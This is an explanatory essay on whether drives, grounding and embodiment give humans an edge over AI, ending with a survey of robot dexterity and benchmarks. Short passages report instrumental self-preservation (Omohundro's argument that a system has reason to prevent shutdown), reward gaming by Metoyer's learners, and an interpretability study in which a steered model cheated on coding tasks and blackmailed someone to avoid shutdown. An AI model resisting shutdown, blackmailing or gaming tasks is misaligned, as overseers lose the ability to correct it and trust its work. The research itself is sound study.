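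Landgrebe and Smith (2021) claim in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* that nobody can engineer even an insect's intelligence without a fundamental change in mathematics and physics. They argue that animals and their surroundings are complex systems, in which new elements keep appearing and old regularities break down. A mathematical model needs a fixed set of variables, so they conclude that no model can capture such a system well enough. For example, they say nobody can define the pattern of rewards a fruit fly meets in its life, so nobody can train a machine on it. They also argue that artificial evolution can't solve the problem, because natural evolution relied on every organism's built-in drive to survive and reproduce, which we do not know how to engineer.

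But homeostatic reward does not require anyone to predict the pattern. The designer specifies a set point and how to measure the distance to it, and the events come from the world. A learner trained this way may still fail when its surroundings change, but animals can fail then too. Landgrebe and Smith themselves note that the housefly cannot adapt to a window pane, and they do not conclude that flies lack intelligence or drives.

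One of their main examples is also out of date. They used a self-driving car in the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco to illustrate surroundings for which nobody could collect adequate training data or define adequate rewards. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers around that city. This shows that a machine can manage a good deal of unpredictability without an exact model of it, though not that machines can cope with any surroundings, since the taxis have detailed maps and can call on remote staff for help.

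In their later book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, they hold that there "cannot be a machine will", because every AI application rests on human intentions. But a drive can work the same way whether people chose it, as they choose a machine's reward, or no one did, as with hunger in animals. Metoyer's learners also show that a machine can pursue something other than what its designer wanted, since they were meant to open doors and many preferred to press the button.

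### Staying on without an instinct

A machine may also act to preserve itself without any survival drive. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is switched off. A program in charge of a year-long research project will not finish if someone shuts it down partway through. If it can work that out, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though it has no fear of death and no set point for being alive.

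This reason is weaker than an animal's in one respect, because it depends entirely on the goal. If another copy of the program could finish the project just as well, the first copy would have no reason to avoid being switched off. It also applies only to a system that already understands its situation and can plan ahead. A newborn animal cannot reason that it must eat to achieve something next year, so it needs hunger. Inborn drives are therefore most useful early in learning, and a machine that gets its first knowledge from human records might need them less.

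### Whether a drive has to be felt

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a different reason for doubting that machines could have drives like ours. In *Being You* (2021) and later work, he argues that consciousness is closely tied to life. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body in order to keep it alive, and we experience those predictions as emotions and moods. Unlike a computer, a living body has to rebuild itself continually. Seth therefore thinks machines of the present kind are unlikely to feel anything, however clever they become, though he does not claim to have proved it.

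If Seth is right, Metoyer's learners have needs that they do not feel, and a robot with electronic skin pulls its arm away without being in pain. This matters a great deal for how people ought to treat machines, but less for the argument that people have an edge in intelligence, which is about what machines can do. Seth himself insists that intelligence and consciousness are different, and that one can exist without the other.

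To argue from Seth's view to a human edge, someone would have to add that a drive works only if the creature feels it. Felt pain does seem useful, since it interrupts, is hard to ignore, and teaches quickly. But these are all effects on behaviour or learning, and engineers can try to build each one separately. If they succeed in a machine that doesn't feel, then feeling isn't necessary. If anything able to do all this must feel, then a machine that does it feels too, and Seth is wrong that feeling requires life. Humans keep the edge only if feeling is necessary and only living things can have it. In that case, there should be some task at which machines with engineered drives keep failing because they don't feel, and nobody has yet identified one.

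### Emotion-like states in language models

Language models have no body to regulate, and no one gave them hunger or fear. They might still have picked up something like emotions from human writing, since predicting what an angry person will say next requires some representation of anger. Researchers at Anthropic looked for such representations in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

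Researchers had a language model write stories about characters who felt a particular emotion, and recorded the patterns of activity inside the network. They did this for more than a hundred emotion words, then artificially strengthened some of the patterns. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly and, in a fictional scenario, to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Strengthening the "calm" pattern had the opposite effect.

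Like emotions in people, these patterns change which action the model chooses. But they mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's, and do not last the way a mood does. They also differ from homeostatic drives because the model has no level to restore and nothing that runs out. The researchers stressed that their results do not show that the model feels anything. They were studying their employer's product, so independent replication would be valuable.

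Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had earlier tested whether models would give up points in a game to avoid pain. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), they told several models to score as many points as possible, but added that the highest-scoring choice would come with pain of a stated intensity. Some models went for points when the pain was mild and gave them up when it was severe. Others avoided even mild pain.

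The pain existed only as a word in the instructions, so the models may have been imitating how people write about such choices. Imitation can still guide behaviour sensibly in situations that people have often described. It is less likely to help a robot whose joint is wearing out in a way nobody has written about, because the robot would need a signal from its own body.

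## Whether understanding requires a body

A robot may need a body to detect a worn joint, but it is less obvious that a system needs one to understand the word "joint" or anything else. People who say understanding requires a body may be making any of three claims.

The strongest claim is that bodily processes are part of thought. On this view, understanding the word "kick" consists partly of activity in the brain areas that move the leg. A more moderate claim is that a mind needs a body to develop. An adult might be able to think about kicking without using those brain areas, but only because they kicked things as a child. The weakest claim is that a body is a good source of data. Kicking a ball is a quick way to learn how balls move, but a learner that got the same information another way would be no worse off.

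These claims have different consequences for machines. If human thought is partly bodily, a machine might still think in some other way. If every mind needs a body in order to develop, a model that learns only from text will never develop a mind, however large it is. If a body is only a good source of data, engineers can still do without one, at extra expense.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

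In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not just to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each word they look up is explained in characters they can't read, and looking those up leads only to more characters. They might learn which characters tend to appear together, but they would never find out that one of them means "horse".

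Someone who already speaks another language might eventually learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, since they can guess that Chinese speakers talk about much the same things as everyone else. A computer that has only symbols is worse off, like someone trying to learn a first language from the dictionary. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to things through the senses and defining the rest in terms of those. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

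In *Language writ large*, Harnad says that language models completely lack this kind of grounding. He suggests that some of their apparent understanding may come from constraints inherent in human language at scale. According to Bakshi, Harnad thinks that giving a model pictures as well as text only replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image dictionary, because the images are statistical codes too.

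This objection seems to rule out human sight as well. The brain receives only nerve impulses from the eyes, and these carry information about horses because horses reliably cause them. A photograph depends on what was in front of the camera in much the same way. A fairer objection is that a model lacks interaction, since it can't walk around the horse in a photograph or feed it.

Researchers also disagree about whether text alone can ground a symbol. Ordinary text is more informative than Harnad's dictionary because people write it about the world, so its patterns partly follow the world's. A reader with enough accounts of train journeys, for instance, could work out roughly which towns are close together. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) treats the debate as open and describes research that looks for measurable differences between the concepts of text-trained and grounded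 models. If no such differences exist, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question.

Grounding also differs from having a body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that concepts can be grounded in more than the body, for example in environmental regularities like the downward pull of gravity, so a system might have grounding without a body.

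### Ma and Narayanan's argument

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that this combination is enough for intelligence. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and an agent as anything that continuously senses and acts in some environment. A program can therefore be an agent without a body, as *Intelligence without Robots* also argued. Their argument runs:

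1. An agent is intelligent if it is motivated, can predict what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. To be motivated, an agent must rank some situations above others. Symbols alone provide no ranking, so it must come from something outside them. This requires grounding but not a body.
3. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.
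4. To understand causes, an agent must act and observe what changes. It needs an environment with consistent rules, but the environment can be digital.
5. To learn from experience, an agent needs a way to value situations and a way to reach better ones. Grounding supplies the values, and programs without bodies have already learned chess and Go by trial and error.
6. An agent can therefore be intelligent without a body, but not without grounding.

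Ma and Narayanan first took five established definitions of intelligence and argued that an agent with all four properties would satisfy each of them. A body seems most necessary at the step about motivation, since Damasio ties good decisions to the regulation of a living body. Ma and Narayanan reply that staying alive is just a long and difficult goal in a changing world. A digital goal of similar difficulty could demand as much intelligence.

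They don't think prediction is enough because of the step about causes. A model that has read thousands of fault reports may predict that "restart the server" follows "the site is down". To find out whether restarting fixes the site, it has to restart the server on some occasions and not on others and compare the results, which it can do without arms or legs.

Intelligence does not require a body if the four properties are enough for intelligence and one agent can have them all without a body. Ma and Narayanan argue for each property separately, which does not show that one agent could have all four at a human level. A Go program, for example, learns very well from experience, but only on a board of 361 points with rules that never change.

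Ma and Narayanan try to fill this gap with a thought experiment. A language model with a memory, programming tools and internet access has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell fixes to other people's code, compare what each kind of work brings in, and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative person sets the goal and then only follows the model's instructions. They claim that an ideal version of this agent could complete arbitrarily complex tasks about as well as that person could.

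Much of this is plausible, since software agents already find and fix faults in code. But the person transfers the money and passes the identity checks, so the agent still relies on a human body for some steps. The example shows how much an agent could do without its own body in a world full of people who have them, but leaves open how the agent gained its abilities. A language model learned its words from people who had bodies.

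### How much the definitions settle

Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that different interpretations of their terms could lead to different conclusions, as their treatment of physical intuition shows. They say intelligence means mastery of one's own environment, so an agent in a digital environment can be intelligent without knowing how a stack of plates will fall. But one of their five definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures success "in a wide range of environments", and Bakshi's definition covers every domain. By either definition, an agent that could never learn about falling plates would be less than fully intelligent.

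A second reply is that a system can learn about the physical world without entering it. Programs have learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual data alone. Dreyfus and others have objected that symbols carry too little information to stand in for reality, but digital recordings can be very faithful. A continuous signal can be reconstructed without loss from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. A compact disc holds 44,100 samples a second, enough for frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, beyond the range of human hearing. This is a good answer for sound and sight, but it works less well for touch, because there is no comparable stock of recordings of how things feel, such as a jar lid just before it loosens.

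Ma and Narayanan argue against the claim that every mind needs a body to develop, but they agree that a body is a very good source of data. They concede that learning physical intuition without one would be extremely inefficient, and that having a body may be the only tractable way to learn it. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. Someone who thinks machines will be held back by the resources that learning requires could accept nearly all of their argument.

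### Arguing from the only known cases

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, by contrast, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their report came out of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind.

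Part of the disagreement is about what "embodied" means. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act, have a body with physical constraints, and keep an identity over time. A simulated animal that learns to walk in a virtual world is therefore embodied by their definition but not by Ma and Narayanan's. The remaining dispute is whether a learner needs something like a body in something like a physical world, or only an environment that responds consistently to what it does. The internet might be enough for Ma and Narayanan's agent, but it would not give the agent a body in Fellous and colleagues' sense.

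Fellous and colleagues cite as evidence that the only agents everyone accepts as intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans. This is weak support for calling a body necessary, because all of those creatures also had parents. Bakshi designed his test for requirements to screen out incidental features like that.

Bakshi lists embodiment, separately from grounding, among his 23 requirements for general intelligence. In his summary table, he cites works on embodiment by Damasio and by George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience, as when they speak of "grasping" a point. These are theories of human thought, so they can't show that every intelligence would need a body.

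He also argues from law that a system whose symbols don't refer to the shared physical world cannot be a witness or sign a contract, because legal reasoning depends on identifying particular people, objects and events. This is a reasonable argument for grounding, but it doesn't show that a body is necessary. Companies have no bodies and still sign contracts, although they do so through people.

### World models before words

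In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how thought grows out of bodily action. Such an explanation would be better evidence that understanding requires a body than a list of creatures that both think and act. They define a world model as knowledge of the hidden state of one's surroundings and of how actions change it. A child who has handled cups knows that a thin one may break, and later attaches the word "fragile" to that knowledge. Engineers build many robots in the opposite order, starting with a language model and then training it to see and act.

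One striking piece of evidence concerns *grid cells*, which help animals keep track of where they are. As a rat moves around an enclosure, each of these cells fires at regularly spaced places that form a hexagonal grid. The same brain system also seems to handle things other than places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch, and let go when it reached a target. Some of the cells that fire at particular locations also fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were. When they later made judgments about these characters, scans showed a grid-like pattern of brain activity, as though they were moving around a map with competence on one axis and popularity on the other.

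These findings suggest that people do some abstract thinking with circuits that evolved for getting around. This supports the claim that thought is partly bodily, but only in a loose sense, since the brain can run these circuits while the person lies still in a scanner.

Grid cells offer less support for the claim that a mind needs a body to develop, because part of the system exists before the animal has explored anything, and an animal with so much innate structure needs experience mostly for calibration. Pezzulo and colleagues report that grid-cell activity can precede experience of navigation, and that movement then aligns the inborn map with the world. They describe something similar in the worm *C. elegans*. When researchers held a worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons, the activity kept passing through the patterns for crawling forward, reversing and turning.

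Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear which features of animal learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. They say that learning by acting and learning from recorded data might lead to similar representations of some subjects, such as space. They think the biological order may be most useful for robots that have to get on with people.

### Sentences and arm movements

Psychologists have looked for more direct signs that understanding uses the body. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported the action-sentence compatibility effect, one of the best-known results in the field. People judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. They answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement towards the body for "Courtney handed you the notebook". According to *Spatial and Motor Aspects in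 the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"*, the effect appeared for abstract sentences as well as concrete ones.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, so laboratories ran a large joint test with a plan they had registered in advance. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) published the results in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Both Glenberg and Kaschak were among the authors. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* reports that eighteen laboratories tested more than 1,000 people, enough to detect even a small effect, and that the average effect was close to zero.

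The same paper notes that the results in almost every laboratory formed two clusters, one showing the expected effect and the other its opposite. It adds that the procedure was complicated. Participants heard the sentences instead of reading them, had to decide each time whether to respond, and got a new signal on each trial showing which way to move. Two real effects may have cancelled out, but this pattern was noticed only after the main prediction failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

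Even a successful replication would not have settled whether understanding requires a body. *Sentence-based mental simulations* argues that people might be responding to the last words they heard, such as "to you", without simulating the meaning of the whole sentence. If they do simulate it, a difference in reaction time still can't show that the simulation is necessary. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: bodily simulation may be necessary for knowledge, useful but not necessary, or neither.

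Brain damage is more informative, because it can show what happens when part of the system stops working. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that damage to the motor cortex makes it harder for people to process action words, which suggests that the motor system contributes to processing them. The failed replication removes one of the better-known arguments that thought is partly bodily, but it doesn't refute the claim, and it has no bearing on whether a mind needs a body to develop.

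### Colour without sight

Many people who have been blind from birth know a good deal about colour. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, know that colours form a circle, and can work out the causes and effects of an object's colour. If understanding "red" consisted of reviving past experiences of red, we would expect them to understand very little about it.

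Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. This may be because people often mention that elephants are big but seldom compare bears with cows.

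Agreement between blind and sighted people is also greater for things like bananas and stop signs than for manufactured objects whose colour has no function, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026). A person can work out why a stop sign should be a conspicuous colour, but not why a particular mug is blue.

Blind people also share some associations that seem purely visual. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who went blind early in life tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though the tendency is weaker. Language may be enough to pass on the association, and sight may strengthen it.

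This evidence counts against the claim that understanding colour consists of visual processes. It fits the claim that the senses are a good source of data, since language can replace much, but not all, of what sight supplies. Like Helen Keller's case, it is little help in deciding whether a mind needs a body to develop, because blind children still walk, touch, listen and pick things up.

Children who have never been able to move much are a better test of whether understanding requires a body. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles from early in life. Without treatment, children with its intermediate form can usually sit but never walk on their own, and doctors generally describe their intelligence as normal. Severe cerebral palsy is harder to interpret, because the brain injury that impairs movement can also affect thinking directly.

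A general description of that kind is much weaker evidence than a test of what these children understand about objects or space. Unlike a language model, these children also choose where to look, feel other people lift and carry them, and learn that a cry or a word brings someone to help. Their development counts against the idea that a child must crawl and walk to think, but they still develop with bodies.

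### Words for smelling and grasping

Language models have no body, so they are a more extreme test than any person could be. Xu and colleagues compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings that people had given in two earlier surveys, using nearly the same instructions. Some questions were about qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were about how much people experience the thing through smell, touch or another sense, or through actions of the hand, foot or another part of the body. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing.

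Because people don't agree perfectly with one another, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with a person to how well two people agreed. They counted the cases in which the model's agreement was not reliably lower.

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

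Models do worst on movement, as someone who stresses the body's role in understanding would expect. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about how they move, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Better data could solve the problem under the first explanation, but perhaps not under the second.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features related to sight. How closely a feature related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, although the corresponding figure for Google's two models was only 26%. The models also differed in other ways, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. But if they explain some of it, other people's photographs gave the model part of what a body would have provided.

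The models in that study date from 2023. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap by giving GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. They measured how closely the model's arrangement of words by sensory and motor similarity matched the human one. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577 and also improved the model on movement, even though those ratings covered only the senses.

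The model therefore did not need a body of its own for most of this improvement. But it learned from ratings by people with bodies, and what it learned was fairly narrow. When the researchers trained it on questions and answers instead, its ratings improved much less.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever came to mind. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experiences, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer emotions and inner states, a difference that ratings can hide. Across 293 words, no model's mix of answers correlated above 0.37 with the human mix, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models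 were not reliably closer to people.

The human answers in that experiment came from a study of German words, while the models answered in English, so translation may explain part of the gap. But a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result: the best model score was about 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words for their connection with qualities such as colour, touch and emotion, the best reached about 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models can evidently reproduce much of what people associate with a word, but their answers include less of it when nobody asks. This could be because they lack a body, or because they were trained as assistants, since someone who asks an assistant about justice usually wants to hear about law and fairness, not about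 how it feels to lose a court case.

All three studies measure how closely a model's associations resemble a person's, not how well it understands. A model that responds to "justice" with "law" before "anger" hasn't misunderstood the word. To show that this difference gives humans an advantage, someone would have to find tasks that models do badly because they lack bodily associations. Tasks that involve handling real objects are the obvious candidates.

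## Physical skill in people and robots

A chess program can beat any grandmaster, but it needs a person or a good robot arm to move the pieces. In 1988 Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". Like Brooks, he explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by how long each ability has been evolving. Natural selection has improved the circuits for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people find abstract thought hard because it has had so little time to evolve, not because it is hard in itself.

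Erdil (2024) pointed out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the age of a skill can't be the whole explanation. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. He added a second condition, that doing the task better must have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly. Erdil used this argument and the amount of available training data to predict that AI would take over much of mathematics, software engineering and novel-writing before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

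A rival explanation is that robots lag behind people in physical skill only because they lack training data. People have written a great deal of text, but hardly anyone has recorded movements in a form that robots can learn from. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot's training data must also link what the robot saw to what its motors did, and the largest such collection reported at the time held about one year's worth.

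If evolution is the main obstacle to engineering an old skill, the skill should stay hard even when data is plentiful. If a lack of data is the main obstacle, the skill should become much easier soon after someone finds a plentiful source. Two cases, sight and walking, favour the data explanation. Sight is ancient, but machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012, when researchers began training large networks on graphics processors with very large sets of labelled photographs. Legs are far older than hands that can use a tool, so by Moravec's reasoning walking should be harder to engineer than tool use. But Goldberg reports that simulated practice works well for walking robots, and even for backflips, while it is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Walking robots therefore had a plentiful source of accurate practice that robots handling objects lacked.

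The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Playing tic-tac-toe is easy for people and machines, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but researchers find neither kind of task interesting. If they consider only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, whatever is hard for people will seem easy for machines, and vice versa. This is a good reason not to use the paradox as a general forecasting rule, but building a skilful robot hand is still hard.

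### Why a hand is hard to copy

Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. When she tried again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled with the one she finally got hold of, and took about four times as long. She could still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

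The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, according to the review that Brooks cites. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors measure muscle length and tendon tension. People also use what an object seems to be made of to predict how much force they will need, and they correct themselves quickly if they guess wrong, as when a milk carton they lift turns out to be empty.

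Physical skill also depends on timing. When a glass begins to slip, a person tightens their grip within about a tenth of a second, usually before thinking about it. A robot that sends a picture to a large model and waits for instructions may respond too late.

Soft skin and springy tendons make many small errors harmless. The force of a contact depends roughly on its stiffness, k, and on how far the finger pushes beyond the point of first touching, x:

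F = kx

Suppose a robot misjudges the height of a table by one millimetre. If its finger and arm together have a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, it presses on the table with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram suitcase. With a stiffness of one newton per millimetre, it presses with only one newton, about the weight of a small apple. Engineers can easily make a soft finger, but softness makes it harder to know exactly where the fingertip is, and the finger still has to be strong.

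Brooks writes that no one has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most robots in factories and warehouses use a pair of parallel jaws or a suction cup.

### Brooks's case against learning from video

In 2025, Tesla and Figure were planning to train their humanoid robots largely on videos of people using their hands. Brooks argued that this would not produce dexterity, because a video shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. Fingers on a jar lid, for instance, look much the same whether they are resting or gripping hard.

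To support this, Brooks compared touch with speech, pictures and text, where machine learning has had spectacular success. He argued that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form suited to human senses or human language, although admirers of machine learning often credit its success to learning everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, drawing on work by telephone engineers who needed to know which parts of the signal a listener could not do without. Image systems used convolutional networks, modelled partly on animal vision. Language models work on fragments of writing, which people had already invented to carry language across time and distance. No such technology exists for recording touch and playing it back.

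Brooks also thought that most projects were teaching robots the wrong thing. They train a robot to choose its next action directly from its current sensor readings, whereas a person lighting a match seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust each step.

The comparison with speech and pictures is the weaker part of his case. Convolutional structure helps, but Pandey and colleagues' vision transformers matched newborn chicks without it. Better methods may also reduce the need for specially prepared touch data. His point about missing forces is harder to answer, though a robot could learn the general course of a task from video and then learn the forces by practising with its own sensors. The woman with numb fingertips did light her match, so a robot with poor touch might manage many tasks, though slowly.

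Brooks does not rule out dexterous robots. He praises a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a robot hand sits about ten centimetres from the operator's hand and copies its movements, while the operator feels forces at the joints. He forecasts that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use. He discloses a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.

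### From a picture to a movement

Many of the leading robot systems are vision-language-action models. A typical one works like this:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, a person gives an instruction such as "put the lemon in the bowl", and sensors measure the angles of the robot's joints.
2. A network pretrained on pictures and text combines all this. Because of its pretraining, it may recognise a lemon even if no lemon appeared in the robot's own training data.
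3. A second network, often called the action expert, produces motor commands for roughly the next second.
4. The robot carries out some of these commands, takes new pictures and starts again.

Most robot training is imitation. The model is given what a human operator saw and adjusted until its commands resemble the operator's. But reducing the average error can fail badly. If half the operators reached to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the average path goes straight into the bottle. Many models therefore start from random commands and learn to refine them in several small steps into one plausible movement, either to the left or to the right.

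The demonstrations come mainly from remote operation, in which a person steers the robot through the same short task hundreds of times. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, points out that operators usually feel no force at the robot's wrists, have little control over individual fingers, and achieve a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

Simulation can supply far more practice, but small errors in how it models friction or the bending of materials make it a poor way to learn to handle objects. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is very difficult.

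Goldberg prefers to put robots to work on narrow jobs and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He calculated that filling the whole gap at the 2025 rate would take 100,000 years, but he doesn't expect the rate to stay so low. By July 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi had trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement data, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). That is over 11 years of data, roughly ten times the collection Goldberg described but only about one nine-thousandth of his 100,000 years. A robot model that starts with a pretrained network may not need as much, though.

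### What robots managed in 2026

In April the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released a model that it says can do tasks absent from its training data. The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes the model as showing the first signs of recombining old skills to solve new problems, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. In one of the company's tests, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, although nobody had collected folding data on that robot. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company says experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempt with the same machine. The model had already learned to fold laundry on other robots, so in this test it was applying a familiar task to a new body.

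BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* reports that in a test with an air fryer, the robot at first succeeded 5% of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, it succeeded 95% of the time. Evidently the model could already make the necessary movements but lacked a good way of choosing and ordering them. The robot also couldn't make toast from a single command, though it could if someone talked it through the steps.

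Physical Intelligence designed and scored these tests itself. Other research groups have since compared its earlier models with their own, but they have an incentive to make their own look better. *LM-X* (2026) tested three models on seven tasks across four kinds of robot. Each model got the same demonstrations and attempted each task 20 times. The researchers' own model succeeded 73.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.7% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and 36.4% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Yet π0.5 averaged 65% on four different tasks in *Beyond Which* (2026). Success rates evidently depend heavily on who picks the tasks and how they prepare the model.

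*Beyond Which* describes a new model that picked out the right block from among others 90% of the time and succeeded 85% of the time when the task depended on judging distance. When it had to insert one object into another, it succeeded 55% of the time, up from 35% for the model it was built on. A person would rely heavily on touch for insertion.

Robots handle unfamiliar objects better than they used to. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a score of 82.5% on long tasks with new objects, compared with 47.5% for a similar model without the same robot pretraining. One version of the test replaced every object with a new kind of object, such as a toy chicken. The score includes partial credit, so a robot that completed two of three steps earned about two-thirds of a point.

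All these numbers come from small samples. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere between 80.5% and 95.9%. By the same method, a robot that succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts could have a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. A demonstration video is even weaker evidence, because it shows that a robot has done a task but not how often it fails. For example, Genesis AI (2026) announced "human-level" manipulation in May with a video of its robot cracking an egg with one hand, solving a Rubik's Cube in the air and playing the piano.

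### Tests by outsiders

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested nine general-purpose language models as controllers of a simulated humanoid. The models wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model got five practice runs per task, then attempted the task in rooms with a new layout and lighting. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and could play a toy piano.

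None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers.

A second simulated test, RoboDojo, includes specialised robot models. It comes from a group of universities and has 42 tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average of any model, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it owed this to tasks requiring general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with precise work, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were better at precise work but worse at tasks that required understanding what the objects meant. Including even a couple more of the tasks that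 Astra was bad at might have put another model first.

Both tests are independent of the companies whose models they rank. But simulators are least reliable when objects touch, so the simulator may have caused some of the failures, and some of the successes might not carry over to a real robot. In a physical experiment by Robocurve, Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. The experimenters then gave it better tools for setting speeds and for sending several commands at once, and the same model succeeded in all ten attempts, taking a median of four minutes. So part of its slowness came from the connection between model and robot, though a person could still do the job much faster, in a few seconds.

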